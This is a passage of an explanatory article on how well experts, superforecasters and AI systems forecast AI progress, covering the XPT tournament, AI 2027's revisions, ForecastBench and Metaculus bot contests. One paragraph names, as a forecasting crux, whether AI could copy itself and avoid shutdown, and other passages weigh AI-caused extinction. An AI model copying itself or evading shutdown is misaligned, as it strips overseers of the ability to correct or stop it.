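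The answers also depended on the wording. The superforecasters' median date of 2060 was for a system that passes a list of tests. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or to transform society as deeply.

Who took part, who dropped out and how the questions were asked may have affected both groups' risk figures. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long worried about AI. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee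 thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect, but the XPT did not test it.

Few people changed their minds, even though the Forecasting Research Institute paid them to persuade each other. Some participants later blamed the format. They had debated in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

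### A longer argument between 22 people

FRI tested the first of these explanations in April and May 2023 by giving people more time and letting them talk by video. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of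 GPT-4. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, the medians show how far apart informed people can be, but do not represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal their current 25%. A crux can therefore change one person's estimate a good deal and still do little, on average, to narrow the gap between two people.

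One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points on average.

The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned). They disagreed about speed, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly,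 and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the precedent of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

### What the 2025 scoring showed

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

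The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from one's own field.

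Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules were hard to beat here because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

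The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The XPT's results so far therefore give no reason to trust the low estimates over the high ones, or the reverse. This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters on extinction, since their reputation comes from short-run accuracy.

One estimate may still be more credible than the other, and skill may still matter on distant questions. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about uneventful outcomes, are a poor test of who understands AI. The experts' better results on the AI questions are some evidence that they judge the pace of progress better, but someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about whether it ends in extinction. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by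 then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### The record up to late 2026

FRI now collects such forecasts continuously. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and is due to run for three years, surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In spring 2026, FRI asked the panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the median date as 2050. That is 20 years later than the Metaculus date, though the two questions use different criteria for AGI.

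In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared forecasts of AI progress with outcomes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

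| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
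| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but the list includes ones Todd got wrong.

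Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at only 5%.

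Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so a 5% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. The misses are also not independent, because one mistake about the speed of AI progress could produce all of them. But a well-calibrated group should also have overestimated some abilities by wide margins, and Todd's list has no example of that.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

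The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over all coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than forecast.

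The project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. After that grading, its forecasters expected full coding automation in 2029 or later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they had expected.

A bigger change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. With such AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave the first milestone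 only even odds of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

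They then tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These methods all extend the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Good forecasters revise after a surprise, but a model that has just failed is an unreliable basis for a forecast only months ahead.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, but that none seemed especially reliable.

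### Why so many forecasts were too low

One explanation is that forecasters are cautious about predicting change. Most political situations don't change within three months, so a forecaster who expects little change usually scores well. The sceptics in FRI's follow-up reasoned similarly about AI. But the XPT's forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so a bias towards the status quo cannot be the whole explanation.

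Forecasters may also have misread exponential growth in benchmark scores. Todd admits overlooking that, when a low score grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and keeps adding two points will expect 10% three steps later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%.

Progress also sped up after 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often placed forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, similarly allowed for a faster trend, forecasting that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI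 capabilities (again)*, raised the year-end estimate to more than 100 hours. METR's range for the new model was 5 to 66 hours, so the measurement was very uncertain.

If AI progress sped up, a run of low forecasts may reflect bad luck more than bad method, and Alexander reports that some experts see no problem to explain. This defence works better for forecasts from early 2025 than for later ones. By summer 2026 the faster trend was well known, yet leading forecasters still gave the Millennium problem only a 5% chance.

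However, forecasters sometimes overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that some people have long timelines because they doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards general AI. Benchmark scores higher than these people forecast therefore don't show that their timelines are wrong.

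The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes this case with companies' own data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The benchmark figures were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the figures from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too high for both. OpenAI's real-world figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trends predicted.

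Naam considers several objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. The second objection matters most for the AI Futures Project's new dates. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, while METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up covers only Anthropic. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders cannot yet check whether real work there has kept up with the benchmarks.

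## AI systems as forecasters, compared with the best humans, 2022 to 2026

The AI systems whose progress forecasters underestimated can also make forecasts. Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on forecasting questions since 2022, and at first the models did badly. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 the yes-or-no questions from a live tournament, and it did not significantly beat a constant guess of 50%. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of twelve models. Over a three-month tournament, the combination's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. In the same year, Halawi and colleagues came close to the accuracy of human crowds with a system that searched the news before forecasting.

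### How a forecasting system works

A language model's knowledge ends with its training data, so current systems give it recent information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the system from the developer Cassi AI that led the institute's ongoing test in July 2026.

Suppose the question is whether US health authorities will report at least 10,000 human cases of H5 bird flu by the end of the year. The system first splits it into smaller questions, such as how many cases there have been so far and how fast the number is growing, and writes search queries. It then retrieves material and drops whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models use the rest to make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a single probability.

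Other developers use much simpler methods. In January 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that xAI, then one of the two top outside teams, gave its Grok model the question, search tools and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts.

Metaculus runs simple bots to compare models. Each one searches the internet, gives the model a prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five of the model's forecasts. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about, and a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these bots came second of 96 in Metaculus's contest for bots. In spring 2026 the best came 18th of 173, which suggests that more elaborate procedures now make a difference. More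 reasoning also seems to help. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the one that reasoned more did better in every pair.

### Why tests on past events can leak answers

Developers want to know quickly whether a change has improved their system, but real questions can take months to resolve. Many therefore test on past events and try to hide everything that happened after a chosen date, which is hard to do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a search with a date limit still returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol. Even if such an article doesn't mention the riot, its appearance in the results is a clue.

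The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone building a test in 2026 includes the question of whether a law will pass before 2030. The tester can only use questions with known answers, and this answer is known only if the law has already passed. Every question of this kind must therefore have the answer "yes". Testers can avoid this by using only questions that could have been settled either way by the time they build the test.

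Testers who write questions from later news introduce a subtler bias. A company that has since closed gets less coverage, so the test will contain fewer questions about it than forecasters would have faced at the time.

These problems make some early claims of parity hard to assess. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but on questions that had already resolved. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market. A combination of the two forecasts was more accurate than the market alone, so the system seems to have added some information. FutureSearch, which also sells AI forecasts, does most of its development on resolved questions, but its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* treats live contests as "the test of record".

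### ForecastBench

FRI built ForecastBench to avoid leaks by asking only about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes the first comparison, in which superforecasters clearly beat the best model. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on some questions and 0.136 when they could not.

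ForecastBench now issues 500 questions every two weeks, half of them dataset questions and half market questions, and the two types count equally toward the overall score. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The market questions come from Metaculus and three other forecasting or betting sites. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties over four months.

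Because forecasters answer different questions, FRI adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it compares a forecaster's error with the market's. A Brier score of 0.04 is good if the market scored 0.09 but poor if it scored 0.01. On dataset questions, FRI uses a statistical model to separate each question's difficulty from each forecaster's skill.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a trend that would bring them level with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December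 2025 to January 2028.

The systems reached parity slightly earlier than that. They matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, FRI announced that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and Cassi's became the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. Cassi's overall p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

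Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports later scores on ForecastBench's newer scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and the public 62.8, all closer to 50 than to 100.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment also considers many of the questions too easy to answer from data, and notes that even the market questions include one on whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

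Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concedes part of the first objection. It warns that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The newest systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered. FRI also says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, because the margins of error overlap so much. However, Good Judgment does not mention that the human score is the median of many superforecasters' forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast.

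FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to solve little if people again forecast only once.

Superforecasters had raised similar doubts. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, their median prediction was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, while experts said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents did not think this would mean much. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

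Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may just copy the market. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its good score on market questions was therefore weak evidence of its own ability.

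In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the scores a forecaster could get just by copying market prices. In August 2026, submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on market questions, and submitting the price on the day of the deadline would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so copying does not explain Cassi's result. It may explain many of the others, since three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than the displayed price. FRI's own basic models, which cannot search for news, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least some of them used them in their reasoning.

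Luck is harder to rule out. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market by a margin that would be significant in a single test, and neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Chance alone would produce about two results this good among the about 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market.

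Dominus gives the two results more weight because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. That is justified for the superforecasters, but FRI had singled out Cassi because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard. The test also put everyone at a slight disadvantage, because it compared them with the market price on the day of the deadline, which was more accurate than the price they were shown. Some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw.

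Scores from different dates are not comparable, because the scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average difficulty had risen.

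Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But the test covers few cases, because it began with the November 2024 decision and the Fed normally decides on rates only eight times a year. Raising a correct forecast from 92% to 100% also improves the Brier score by less than 0.01.

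### Metaculus's contests between professionals and bots

Metaculus's FutureEval contests answer some of these objections because people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records answered the same 99 questions as the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts, but they answered in the last 90 minutes and so may have had slightly more recent news.

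Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. If an event happens, the bots' score for that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie. When the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it does not.

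| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer score and its p-value of 0.935 come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval beside the score follows from the p-value. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in earlier contests, but that lead had almost disappeared by the time Metaculus published its 2026 results.

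A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such contests. It is not the probability that they are equally good. The summer result would also be unsurprising if the bots were five points worse or five points better. The spring contest gives a narrower range and makes a deficit of more than about five points unlikely. The evidence that the bots have improved since 2025 is much stronger than the evidence that the two teams are equal, because the interval for the second quarter of 2025 lies entirely below the one for spring 2026.

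Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. A forecaster with an advantage of 0.01 needs about four times as many. Metaculus scores its contests differently, so these numbers are only a guide, but 99 questions is clearly a small sample. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' score on market questions is based on 57 questions.

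In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, probably because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard, provides weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but still compares these results to exhibition matches.

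A Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants, so those at the top were probably lucky as well as skilled. Most people also skip many of the questions, while a bot can answer them all. In spring, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. Its result was much less impressive against only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, where it also ranked 33rd.

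### Conditional and causal questions

Most questions in these contests are about how likely an event is or how large some quantity will be, but decision-makers usually want to know how the chances depend on what they do. A health ministry, for example, might want forecasts of COVID-19 deaths with and without a vaccine mandate. Prediction markets seldom offer such conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?"), partly because they must refund every trader when X does not happen.

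The companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. But when FRI tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander, and seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. These experts are working on a test that should give a better measure within a few months.

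Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what causes what. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy will be weak on election day. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, a recession follows 60% of weak economies and 20% of strong ones. The correct forecast is then a 47% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses. A voter who saw only these two figures could wrongly conclude that electing the opposition makes a recession more likely.

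Asking about weak and strong economies separately solves the problem in this example. The chance of recession is 60% in a weak economy and 20% in a strong one, whichever party wins. Real decisions involve many such background factors, and just ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

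Such forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. FRI is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the true effect of the change. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones could be similar in both.
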